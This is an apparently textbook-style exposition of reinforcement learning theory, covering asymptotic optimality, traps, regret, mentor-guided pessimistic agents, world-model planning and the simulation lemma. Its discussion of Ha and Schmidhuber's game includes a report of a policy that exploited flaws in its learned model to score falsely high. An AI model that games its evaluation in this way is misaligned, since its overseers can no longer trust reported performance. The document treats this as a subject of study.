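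### Becoming optimal in the long run

An agent that starts out not knowing its environment will make mistakes, but we can require that it eventually stop making them, whatever its prior. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this requirement. Both use the gap between the optimal value from the agent's current position and the value of its own policy from there. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, the average gap over the agent's life so far shrinks to zero. The weak version allows the agent to keep making mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

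Hutter showed in 2002 that if some policy becomes optimal in this way in every environment of a class, then the Bayes-optimal policy does too. The result doesn't help AIXI, because no policy has this property in the class of all computable environments. Hutter then conjectured that AIXI was at least weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. His proof covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior.

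Lattimore and Hutter proved a more general negative result, that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. In one environment, "up" gives a reward of 0.5, "down" gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. After some time T, a strongly optimal policy must never choose "down" three times in a row, because each such run lowers its value by a noticeable amount. A second environment is identical except that after time T a third consecutive "down" gives a reward of 1, as does every "down" after it. The policy never completes such a run, so it receives the same rewards in both environments. Its value in the second is at most 0.5, although 0.81 was available.

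This argument requires a time T that the policy fixes in advance. Kim and Lee point out that it applies only to deterministic policies. An agent that keeps choosing at random occasionally will eventually choose "down" three times in a row. Their own agent also chooses at random occasionally, and they prove that its gap eventually stays below any chosen tolerance if its hypotheses include the correct one about its own future rewards. Cohen and colleagues describe another randomising agent, Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if it discounts by powers of γ.

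No computable deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, because for any such policy, some environment computes the policy's next action and rewards only the other actions. If the reward at time step k has discount weight 1/(k(k + 1)), no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in all these environments, computable or not. Under these weights, the agent looks further ahead as time passes, and exploring far enough would take up a fixed share of its time.

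Thompson sampling is a simple method that becomes optimal in the long run, unlike AIXI. The agent picks one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then picks again. A robot that gives the bridge a 5 per cent chance of being sound will act as if it is sound in about one period in twenty, and so will soon find out. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves that the value of this policy converges to the optimal value. An optimistic agent acts on the most promising hypothesis that it still considers possible. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves that this agent also becomes optimal in the long run for finite and compact classes of environments.

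### The danger of trying everything

A robot that uses Thompson sampling will also try a bridge that it thinks 95 per cent likely to destroy it. If the bridge does destroy it, the robot still counts as asymptotically optimal, because the criterion compares its policy only with what is possible from its current position, and no policy can do better once the robot is destroyed. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and consider it an apparently unavoidable consequence of learning in environments with traps.

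Cohen and colleagues formalized this worry as a theorem. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to near-maximal rewards forever. In such an environment, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either make it happen or lose the ability to make it happen. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. They call the second outcome incapacitation because an advanced agent in the real world that cannot destroy itself must have lost much of its power to act.

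The proof has two steps. First, suppose the agent tries some course of action only a finite number of times. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen but in which one more attempt would lead to maximal rewards for ever. An agent guaranteed to become optimal in all computable environments cannot ignore this possibility, so it must try every course of action infinitely many times. Second, if some course of action has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 per cent, and its chance of surviving for ever is zero.

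A slightly weaker theorem holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. Cohen and colleagues add that these results apply to all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, whether or not the environment contains a heaven. The theorems concern an infinite future and do not specify how soon the agent is destroyed. They also apply only to agents that do not rule out any computable environment in advance.

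One author recalls wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. It seemed unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out enormously. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

### Low regret

Regret is a stricter standard. It compares the agent's reward with what the optimal policy would have earned from the start, so falling into a trap counts against the agent forever. Regret is usually required to grow more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step shrinks to zero.

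The N-day example shows when this is possible. The table gives the robot's total regret under two policies in three environments.

| Policy | Bridge sound | Bridge closed, harmless | Bridge closed, deadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try the bridge once, then choose the better route | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81N |
| Always take the road | 0.09N | 0 | 0 |

If a closed bridge is harmless, the robot loses at most 0.81 in total by trying it once, and this loss becomes negligible as N grows. If a closed bridge is deadly, the robot cannot keep its regret low both when the bridge is sound and when it is closed. If it tries the bridge early, it loses all its future reward when the bridge is closed. If it never tries, it loses 0.09 a day when the bridge is sound. Choosing at random between these two policies does not help, since it only divides the loss between the two cases.

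Guarantees of low regret therefore assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike cites a result by Peter Auer and colleagues for Markov decision processes in which every state can be reached from every other. With S states, A actions, and an average of d steps to get from one state to another, regret after t steps grows at most roughly as d × S × √(A × t). The bound on average regret per step therefore halves each time t quadruples. Leike also proves that, in environments that need not be Markov, Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than time if the agent can recover from its mistakes.

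Whether an environment is forgiving depends on μ, which the agent doesn't know. Cohen and colleagues warn that agents designed for forgiving environments may fail catastrophically in others, because their designers assumed there would be no catastrophes.

### Planning for the worst plausible case

An agent can also give up some reward in exchange for safety. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that considers only the environments it currently believes most probable, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these environments.

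Suppose the robot is 97 per cent confident that the bridge is strong and gives a 3 per cent chance to its being weak. With β = 0.95, the strong-bridge hypothesis alone covers enough of the robot's belief, so the robot ignores the other hypothesis and crosses. With β = 0.98, it has to consider both. In the worst case, the bridge then offers a 0.72 chance of success and the road 0.81, so the robot takes the road. A Bayes-optimal robot with the same beliefs would cross the bridge, because it averages over both hypotheses and gets a chance of success of about 0.946.

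A pessimistic agent avoids anything new, so it cannot learn much by itself. Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a human or an existing policy that the agent's designers trust. At each step, the agent samples an environment and a possible mentor policy from its beliefs, and estimates how well that policy would do in that environment. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action.

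Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event from a suitably limited class, designers can choose the agent's hypotheses and β so that, with probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent never causes the event if it has not happened before. The designers don't need to know in advance which event to worry about. But the agent's hypotheses must include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and the calculations are intractable in general.

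This agent resembles one with a dogmatic prior because it stays on a familiar path to avoid a disaster it has never tested. Unlike that agent, it has a mentor who can lead it off the path and show it what happens there. Too much pessimism can also be harmful in practice. Cohen and Hutter mention experiments by Chris Gaskett in which an agent that considered the worst possible return did more harm than good.

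A mentor can also help an agent that isn't pessimistic. Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed such an agent, Mentee, which maximises its average value over all the environments it considers possible but leaves exploration to a mentor. It asks for help more often when it expects to learn more from the answer. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

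Both guarantees are relative to the mentor, so they are only as good as the mentor's policy. If the mentor always takes the road, the robot may do so forever, even if the bridge is sound.

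## Planning in a learned model instead of the environment

AIXI is incomputable, so a practical agent usually learns one approximate world model (f) from data and plans in that instead. This substitution changes more than the dynamics, as we can see by looking at a single decision.

### From observation to action

The steps are easy to follow in SIMURA, Deng and colleagues' web-browsing agent. Each component is a language model with its own instructions, and the components exchange ordinary text. Suppose the agent has to find a non-stop flight.

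1. The encoder turns the observation into a belief state. Here it reads the web page and writes a summary, which can leave out distractions such as advertisements.
2. The policy proposes an action, such as filtering the results.
3. The world model predicts the next belief state, here a description of the page that would follow. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the rollout is long enough.
4. The critic scores how much progress the predicted state represents.
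5. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the new page and starts again.

In SIMURA, the proposed actions are also plain text, and another component, the actor, translates the chosen one into a click or a keystroke. A proposal such as "explore the website" can cover several clicks, so the rollout needs fewer predictions and errors have fewer chances to build up.

Other world models use lists of numbers instead of text. In the general scheme that Oh describes, the encoder compresses an image into such a list, and a recurrent state carries information forward from earlier observations. A rollout uses a real observation only at the start. Each later prediction builds on the one before it, so mistakes go uncorrected until the agent acts and observes the environment again.

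### The two decision rules side by side

With the true dynamics, the agent picks the action sequence with the highest expected total of rewards and final value. Xing and colleagues give a rule of the same form for an agent with a world model. Hats mark belief states, and primes mark actions that the agent only proposes:

argmax over a′₀, …, a′_{T′−1} of Σ_{ŝ₁,…,ŝ_{T′}} [ r(ŝ₀) + … + γ^{T′−1} r(ŝ_{T′−1}) + γ^{T′} V_{π,f}(ŝ_{T′}) ] × p_f(ŝ₁ | ŝ₀, a′₀) × … × p_f(ŝ_{T′} | ŝ_{T′−1}, a′_{T′−1})

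| | True rule | Rule with a model | A possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | s, the true state | ŝ, the encoder's estimate | The robot is wrong about where it is |
| Dynamics | p_μ | p_f | The robot has the wrong odds for the bridge |
| Horizon | T | T′, as far as the agent can usefully simulate | The rollout stops before the reward |
| Final value | V_{π,μ} | V_{π,f}, the critic's estimate | The critic undervalues the halfway point |

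The rewards inside the bracket also change, since the agent now computes them from belief states. The resulting policy π*_f, which Xing and colleagues call optimal, is optimal in f, but its value in μ can be much lower.

The errors can interact. Suppose the bridge holds with probability 0.6 and the robot's model predicts this correctly, but its critic values the halfway point at 0.5 instead of 0.9. If the robot looks one step ahead, it estimates the road's value as 0.45 and the bridge's as 0.54, so it takes the bridge. If it looks two steps ahead, the rollout reaches the goal, so the road's estimated value is 0.81 and the critic's mistake no longer matters. Planning over a longer horizon relies less on the critic and more on the model.

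SIMURA simplifies the rule further by dropping the rewards along the way and using only the critic's score at the end. It also compares only the sequences its policy proposes, so it cannot select an excellent action that the policy never proposes.

### Searching at the moment of decision

SIMURA runs new simulations each time it chooses an action. Engineers call this kind of planning model-predictive control when the agent optimises a sequence of actions, executes the first and then replans. According to Xing and colleagues, such planners typically look 1 to 20 steps ahead and try hundreds or thousands of action sequences. With 1,000 sequences of 20 steps, a single decision requires 20,000 predictions.

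The method can learn its model from recorded behaviour, without risky trial and error in the real world. It can also switch to a new goal immediately, because only the scoring changes. But the agent has to repeat the computation at every step, which is a problem when the environment changes quickly. Longer horizons also make the search harder, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially and the model's errors accumulate.

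### Training on simulated experience

An agent can instead simulate in advance and use the results to train a policy. Richard Sutton's Dyna, from around 1990, combines this with the Q-learning rule. After each real step, the agent updates its action values and its model. It then picks some states and actions it has tried before, uses the model to predict the outcomes, and applies the same update rule to these predictions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the term "planning update" for a change to a policy or value that comes from the model rather than the environment.

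In Murphy's corridor, ordinary Q-learning needed a new run to move information about the reward back by each cell. A Dyna agent records every move during the first run, so it can then work out the values 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on without walking the corridor again.

However, simulated experience adds no evidence about the environment. If the robot has crossed the bridge 100 times, a million simulated crossings will only reflect the odds it estimated from those 100. The simulations help the robot work out what its model implies, but they don't correct any error in the estimate.

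Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a policy entirely inside a learned model of a video game. The player has to dodge fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. They proceeded as follows:

1. They recorded 10,000 games played with random actions.
2. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers.
3. They trained a second network to predict the probabilities of the next 64 numbers, and whether the player would die.
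4. They trained a controller to survive as long as possible in the simulated game. It had only 1,088 adjustable parameters, compared with about 6 million in the other two networks.
5. They tested the controller in the real game.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes this work as the first to make such training succeed at scale from pixels and traces the design to a 1990 paper by Schmidhuber.

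In early attempts, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from ever shooting. This is an example of model exploitation, in which training favours a policy because the model overestimates its reward. Ha and Schmidhuber countered it by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the simulated outcomes are.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
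|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the policy scored nearly perfectly in the model but slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scored 210. At 1.15, it did better in the real game than in the harder simulated one, and comfortably passed the 750 steps that count as solving the task. But the scores varied widely between games, and only tests in the real game showed which temperature worked best.

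Random play provided enough data because the game is simple. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber propose alternating between collecting real experience with the current policy and retraining the model, because an agent can reach some parts of an environment only once it has some skill.

They also found that a model can help a controller without simulating futures. In a car-racing game, a controller that saw only the compressed current frame scored 632 on average. When it also received the internal state of the prediction network, it scored 906. That state carried information about what was likely to come next, and the controller could use that information directly.

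Xing and colleagues favour training in a model over searching at every decision, because a trained policy acts quickly and can take distant rewards into account. They say that a school of thought associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun prefers search, objecting that reinforcement learning needs too many trials. They reply that most of the trials can take place in the model. They also want agents to keep the ability to search, so that they can use a fast policy for routine decisions and plan deliberately for the rest.

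### Planning over several models

An agent that is unsure which model is right can plan with a weighted mixture of models. In *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning*, Di Franco (2010) proposed an approximation to AIXI in which each hypothesis is a small recurrent neural network. To choose an action, the agent samples possible continuations, groups them by their next action, and takes the action whose group has the highest average reward. Di Franco left experiments to a sequel.

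For a single trip, a mixture may have no advantage over a single model, because one with p = 0.875 gives the bridge the same value as an equal mixture of the strong bridge and the weak one.

After five successful crossings, the mixture's prediction rises to 0.905, while the single model's stays at 0.875. A planner benefits from this difference only if it also updates the mixture's weights during its rollouts. Di Franco's planner keeps its estimate of the networks' parameters fixed while it simulates, so it averages over its current uncertainty but doesn't account for what it would learn by acting.

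### Certainty equivalence

Planning in one estimated model as if it were true is called certainty equivalence. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows its main weakness with a simple problem. An agent chooses one of many actions in each of L rounds. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent doesn't know which. All the other actions give slightly less than 1.

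If the two possibilities are equally likely, the agent's estimate for action 2 is 0. A certainty-equivalent planner therefore chooses action 1 in every round, however many rounds there are. But trying action 2 in the first round lowers the expected reward for that round by 1, and with probability 0.5 it lets the agent earn 1 more in each of the remaining L − 1 rounds. Trying it is worthwhile when 0.5(L − 1) > 1, that is, when there are more than three rounds.

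With 100 rounds, a Bayes-optimal agent tries action 2 if it gives the good case a probability above 3 per cent. A certainty-equivalent agent that plans with the average reward tries it only if that probability is above 75 per cent.

The planner ignores the benefit because its estimate never changes during a rollout. When it simulates trying action 2, it doesn't update the estimate with the result, so its later choices in the rollout stay the same. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) states that learning an action's true value is worth something only if it would change what the agent does. A certainty-equivalent rollout never includes such a change, so it gives information no value. For the same reason, a certainty-equivalent robot that gives the untested bridge an even chance of being sound takes the road every day, even when it has far more than the ten days that make a test worthwhile.

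Such an agent can still learn by accident. When its model overestimates the value of an action, the agent tries the action, sees the result and corrects the estimate. But it avoids actions whose value the model underestimates, so those errors remain.

The usual remedy is to make the agent act at random now and then. O'Donoghue and colleagues object that this doesn't direct exploration to where it is useful. With 1,000 actions to choose from, a uniformly random choice picks action 2 only once in 1,000 attempts on average, and most of the other attempts are wasted on actions already known to be inferior. In problems with many steps, finding the best policy this way can take exponentially long.

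### Planning through one's own learning

The agent can account for learning by including its knowledge in the state. Until now, a belief state has described where the agent might be, but it can also describe which environment the agent might be in. Trying the bridge then leads either to a state in which the robot knows the bridge is sound or to one in which it knows the bridge is unsound. The best action differs between these states, and an ordinary closed-loop plan takes this into account.

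Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) say in *BAMDP Shaping* that an optimal agent of this kind must "plan through its own learning". They illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed with a guaranteed supply of food. A neighbouring bush has a 10 per cent chance of offering something better, but getting there uses energy. If the caterpillar discounts the future only slightly, it should go and look, because it can stay at the bush if it is better and return to the weed for good if it is not. If it discounts the future heavily, it should stay on the weed and eat.

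The value of a state that includes both the agent's physical situation and its beliefs can be divided into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the physical situation would be worth with the agent's initial beliefs, and the value of information is what the agent gains from what it has learned since. Searching part of a maze and finding it empty has informational value because it narrows the search. Watching random television channels has no informational value, however unpredictable they are.

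Exact planning of this kind requires a great deal of computation. With two actions and two possible outcomes per step, there are 4^20, or about a trillion, different histories of 20 steps, and each may leave the agent with different beliefs. For a single bridge, the robot only needs to count successes and falls, but most problems require keeping track of more. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) describes such planning as intractable even when the environment has very few states, because the set of possible beliefs is continuous or unbounded. O'Donoghue and colleagues add that direct approximations can fail exponentially badly with too little computing time.

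Thompson sampling avoids most of this work. In the problem with the unknown action, it assumes the good case or the bad case at random, and repeats this choice until it happens to try action 2. O'Donoghue and colleagues calculate an average regret of 2 when the two cases are equally likely. Trying action 2 immediately has an average regret of 1.5, so here the simpler method adds only half a point of regret over the agent's whole life.

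### Should a model predict what the agent will see?

A model that is to replace the environment needs a target to learn from, and researchers disagree about what this should be. Xing and colleagues want the model to predict observations. An encoder h turns the current observation o into a belief state, the model f predicts the next belief state after action a, and a decoder g turns the prediction back into an observation. Training reduces the difference from the real next observation o′:

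‖ g(f(h(o), a)) − o′ ‖

LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, does without the decoder. It compares the predicted belief state with the encoder's output for the next observation:

‖ f(h(o), a) − h(o′) ‖

The argument for predicting encoded observations, as Xing and colleagues present it, is that predicting raw observations is intractable and forces the model to predict irrelevant details. A camera beside the river records thousands of leaves whose movement nobody can predict and which don't affect the crossing. A model that has to reproduce the image uses capacity on the leaves, while an encoder can omit them.

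The objection is that the encoder may discard all information about the observations. If h gives the same output for every observation and f always predicts that output, the error is zero and the model has learned nothing. Xing and colleagues prove that this solution always exists, and that when the observations themselves are the target, some other solution does better, provided the observations differ. Designers of joint-embedding models try to prevent the problem by adding terms to the training objective, for instance to make the encoder retain information. Xing and colleagues consider these terms brittle and hard to tune, but their proof doesn't show that training with them will fail.

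They also argue that the joint-embedding error can never be much larger than the observation error, so a low joint-embedding error may hide mistakes that the observation error would reveal. This bound needs an extra condition, because if the encoder doubles every number and the decoder halves it again, the joint-embedding error is twice the observation error. Their practical point still holds, since an encoder that drops a detail also hides any error in predicting it. That is an advantage when the detail is leaves, but it could be fatal when the detail is a crack in the bridge.

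Xing and colleagues' model also predicts a distribution over next states, whereas the joint-embedding model they criticise predicts a single next state. A single prediction of "goal" or "river" can't represent that the bridge holds 95 per cent of the time, unless the predicted state itself encodes the odds.

The two sides' positions are more alike than their formulas make them look. Xing and colleagues agree that an agent doesn't need to plan in pixels, and propose several layers of prediction, from fine sensory detail up to concepts in words. They insist only that the model learn from observations, so that its internal states stay tied to something real.

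### Predicting only what affects value

Neither error distinguishes a leaf from a crack, since neither refers to the reward. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose to judge a model by the values it produces. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions v that assign a number to each state, if it gives the same result as the environment whenever the agent applies the Bellman equation to them. When the model has the rewards right, it is enough that for every state s and action a

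Σ_{s′} p_f(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = Σ_{s′} p_μ(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The probabilities themselves may differ, as long as these averages agree.

Suppose the bridge holds with probability 0.95, but spray from the river often wets the robot as it crosses. Arriving dry and arriving wet are both worth 1, and falling in is worth 0. Suppose also that the robot's model has only one adjustable number, the probability of arriving dry, and splits the remaining probability equally between arriving wet and falling in.

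| | Environment | Best fit to the data | Value-equivalent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives dry | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Arrives wet | 0.38 | 0.215 | 0.05 |
| Falls in the river | 0.05 | 0.215 | 0.05 |
| Value of the bridge | 0.855 | 0.707 | 0.855 |

The model that best fits the observed frequencies gets the probability of arriving dry exactly right, but it overestimates the danger, so the robot takes the road, which is worth 0.81. The value-equivalent model is badly wrong about the spray, but it leads the robot to the right choice. Grimm and colleagues use a similar construction to prove more generally that fitting the data as closely as possible may not find a value-equivalent model, even when one is available.

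They also tested the idea on two small grid tasks and on balancing a pole on a cart. In each case they collected data with random actions, trained one model to fit the data and another for value equivalence, planned in both, and ran the resulting policies in the real environment. The value-equivalent models mostly led to better policies, especially when the models had little capacity. In some tests these models were trained on true value functions, which an agent wouldn't normally know, but they also did better in most tests without this advantage.

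In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues require only that the model give every policy its true value. Many different models can meet this condition, and a policy that is optimal in any of them is also optimal in the environment. Such a model can assign any behaviour to the background of an image if the background doesn't affect value. The paper also shows that the training of MuZero, a game-playing program that plans in a learned model, approximately pursues this goal. But the guarantee holds only if the model gives the true value of every deterministic policy. If training leaves out even one, and that one is the best, the model may give it too low a value and the agent may choose a worse policy.

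A model that ignores so much may not suit another task. Oh regards reuse as a main advantage of world models, since an agent that has learned how its environment behaves can pursue a new goal without learning the dynamics again. Suppose the robot now carries a parcel, and arriving wet is worth only 0.5. The true value of taking the bridge is then 0.9 × (0.57 + 0.19) = 0.684, so the robot should take the road. The value-equivalent model from the table gives the bridge a value of 0.9 × (0.90 + 0.025) = 0.8325, so a robot planning with it would take the bridge.

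To give the right values for both tasks, a model must meet two conditions. The total probability of arriving must be 0.95 for the original task, and the probability of arriving dry plus half that of arriving wet must be 0.76 for the parcel. Only the true probabilities, 0.57, 0.38 and 0.05, satisfy both. Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, fewer and fewer models remain value equivalent as the set of policies and functions grows, until only the true dynamics are left.

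## Theorems on what model error costs

A learned model rarely matches the true dynamics exactly, so an agent that plans with one can lose reward. The standard theorem on the size of this loss is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on efficient exploration. It bounds the difference between a policy's value in a model and its value in the environment.

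### The simulation lemma

The lemma measures model error with a single number. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which equals the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. If the bridge holds with probability 0.8 and the model predicts 0.95, the model's probability is 0.15 too high for the goal and 0.15 too low for the river, so the distance is 0.15. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Let δ be the largest distance between the model's distribution and the true one over all states and actions.

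Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's rewards are correct. The proof compares the value of a policy π in the environment μ with its value in the model f.

1. Write the Bellman equation for π in both. The state's own reward is the same and cancels. What remains is γ times the difference between two averages, that of V_{π,μ} under the true dynamics and that of V_{π,f} under the model's.
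2. Split this difference in two by adding and subtracting the average of V_{π,f} under the true dynamics. The first part is a one-step error, which comes only from the wrong probabilities at this step. The second is the average difference in value at the next state.
3. Treat the next state in the same way, then the one after it, and so on. The total is a sum of one-step errors along real trajectories:

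V_{π,μ}(s₀) − V_{π,f}(s₀) = Σ_{t≥0} γ^{t+1} E[ Σ_{s′} (p_μ(s′ | s_t, a_t) − p_f(s′ | s_t, a_t)) V_{π,f}(s′) ]

4. Bound each one-step error. The model moves at most δ of the probability from some next states to others, which changes the average by at most δ times the range of the values. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so each error is at most δ/(1 − γ).
5. Add up the weights. γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), so

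|V_{π,μ}(s₀) − V_{π,f}(s₀)| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

If the model also gets each reward wrong by up to ε, the bound grows by ε/(1 − γ).

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.9, and the highest possible value is 10. If γ rises to 0.99 and δ stays the same, the bound is 99 out of a possible 100, which guarantees almost nothing. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the number of steps at which the model can be wrong, and the other from the amount of future reward that depends on each step.

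For the robot, the exact sum has only one term. A model with p = 0.95 overestimates the value of crossing a bridge with p = 0.8 by 0.9 × 0.15 × 1 = 0.135, the difference between 0.855 and 0.72. The general bound is 13.5, more than any policy could earn, because it allows for an error of this size at every step and multiplies each error by the largest possible value.

### A tighter bound

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace much of this looseness to double counting. The proof above allows the model to misplace another 1 per cent of the probability at every step, so its bound reaches 200 per cent after 200 steps, even though at most 100 per cent can be misplaced. They instead track the overlap, the probability that the model and the environment assign in common. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap remains after each step. With δ = 0.01,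 at least about 37 per cent is left after 100 steps and 13 per cent after 200.

In the worst case, the probability outside the overlap earns the full reward in one world and nothing in the other. With correct rewards, this gives

|V_{π,μ}(s₀) − V_{π,f}(s₀)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

| γ | Highest possible value | Original bound, δ = 0.01 | Tight bound, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
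| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

This bound is the tightest possible from γ and δ alone, because a simple example attains it. A robot stands on a platform and earns 1 at every step for ever. Its model wrongly predicts a 1 per cent chance per step of falling into the river, where it earns nothing. The error has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to 0.99γ.

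The lemma concerns one policy in two worlds, but a planner has to choose between policies. The model can underrate the best policy and overrate the one the planner picks, so Lobel and Parr bound the planner's loss by twice the amount above. The loss can come close to this bound. Suppose the chance of a fall at each step is zero on platform A and 1.99 per cent on platform B, while the model gives 1 per cent for A and 0.995 per cent for B. No prediction is off by more than one percentage point, but the planner chooses B. With γ = 0.9 it loses about 1.5 out of a possible 10, and the doubled bound is 1.65.

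### A worse model calls for a shorter horizon

Because the bound grows quickly with γ, an agent with a poor model may do better if it plans with a smaller discount factor than the one in its task. Nan Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that an agent should plan over a shorter horizon when data is scarce. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) credits them with first isolating planner overfitting, in which a planner finds shortcuts that exist only in the learned model.

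The tight bound shows the trade-off when the task has γ = 0.99 and the agent plans with a smaller γ′. The agent loses at most 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ′) by neglecting late rewards, but the bound on its loss from model error falls to twice the tight bound at γ′. The table gives the horizon that minimises the sum of these two bounds. Here "horizon" means 1/(1 − γ′), the total weight of all rewards, which is simpler than Kim and Lee's measure.

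| Model error δ | Best planning horizon | Largest possible loss at that horizon | Largest possible loss at the full horizon of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 83 | 65 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 42 | 82 | 99.5 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 96 | 100 |

Below an error of about 0.004, shortening the horizon doesn't improve the guarantee. These are worst cases, and a shorter horizon can also lead to a worse choice. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.95, the road is worth 0.98 and the bridge 0.94, but a robot planning with γ′ = 0.9 would take the bridge.

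### The size of an error does not settle its cost

The simulation lemma gives an upper limit on the loss, and two models of the same bridge show how poorly δ can predict the actual loss. The bridge holds with probability 0.8, and γ is again 0.9.

| Model's p | Model error | Value of the bridge in the model | Robot's choice | True value of that choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.855 | Bridge | 0.72 | 0.09 |
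| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 | Road | 0.81 | 0 |

The first model's error moves p across the threshold of 0.9. The second model's error is twice as large but does not reduce the agent's reward, because it only strengthens a preference that was already correct.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Frontier* that an arbitrarily small model error can reverse the ranking of two actions, as it does for the robot when p is just below 0.9. They also prove that a model can have the largest possible error, a distance of 1, and still give every policy its exact value. For example, suppose the robot always arrives on the left side of the goal and the model always predicts the right side. If both sides are worth the same, the model is value equivalent.

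The effect of model error also depends on where the error occurs. The δ in the lemma is the largest error anywhere, but training usually reduces the average error on recorded data. Suppose the robot's records contain 99 trips by road and one successful trip over a bridge that holds only half the time. A model fitted to these records is exact about the road and predicts p = 1 for the bridge, so its average error per recorded trip is only 0.005. The planner then takes the bridge on every trip and earns 0.45 instead of 0.81. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) warn in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a model may be 99 per cent accurate on average and still fail on one transition that a policy can learn to visit repeatedly.

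The theorems compare several standards for a good model. The strictest requires the right probabilities for whole trajectories, and a looser one requires the right value for every policy. The loosest requires only the right optimal value, which doesn't ensure that an agent using the model will act well. For example, a model in which the road is closed and the bridge holds with probability 0.9 has the correct optimal value of 0.81, but a robot that plans with it will take the bridge, which is really worth 0.72.

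Dann and colleagues favour the standard based on policy values. They train the model against an opponent that searches for the policy whose value the model gets most wrong, then update the model to reduce that error. The sum in the simulation lemma is a discounted total of one-step errors along real trajectories, so it has the same form as a value. This suggests using reinforcement learning to find the worst policy, and Dann and colleagues prove that the search is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is the one-step error, as measured by a learned critic. In their continuous-control experiments, the method cut prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. It needs real data from the places the opponent's policies visit, which can be dangerous.

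### When a model reverses a ranking

In Ha and Schmidhuber's video game, the controller exploited its model by moving so that the simulated monsters never fired. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this kind of failure precisely. Two sets of dynamics are exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if some policy π is better than another policy π′ under one set of dynamics and worse under the other. If the robot can only choose between always taking the bridge and always taking the road, the model with p = 0.95 is exploitable and the one with p = 0.5 is not.

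With more policies to rank, the second model becomes exploitable too. A policy that takes the road but stops for good halfway one time in four is worth 0.75 × 0.81, or about 0.61. The bridge is really worth 0.72, but the model with p = 0.5 assigns it only 0.45 and so wrongly ranks it below this policy.

The paper proves that this is nearly unavoidable. Suppose the set of policies contains an open subset, meaning that it includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are only slightly different. Then any two sets of dynamics are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

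The argument relies on a policy's value changing smoothly with its action probabilities. At each policy, each set of dynamics has a direction in which the value rises fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change to the policy raises its value under one set of dynamics and lowers it under the other. The policies before and after this change then form a reversed pair. If the directions agree throughout the open subset, the two rankings are identical everywhere. This last step is the hardest to prove, and it uses the fact that value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so a relation that holds in a small region extends to all policies.

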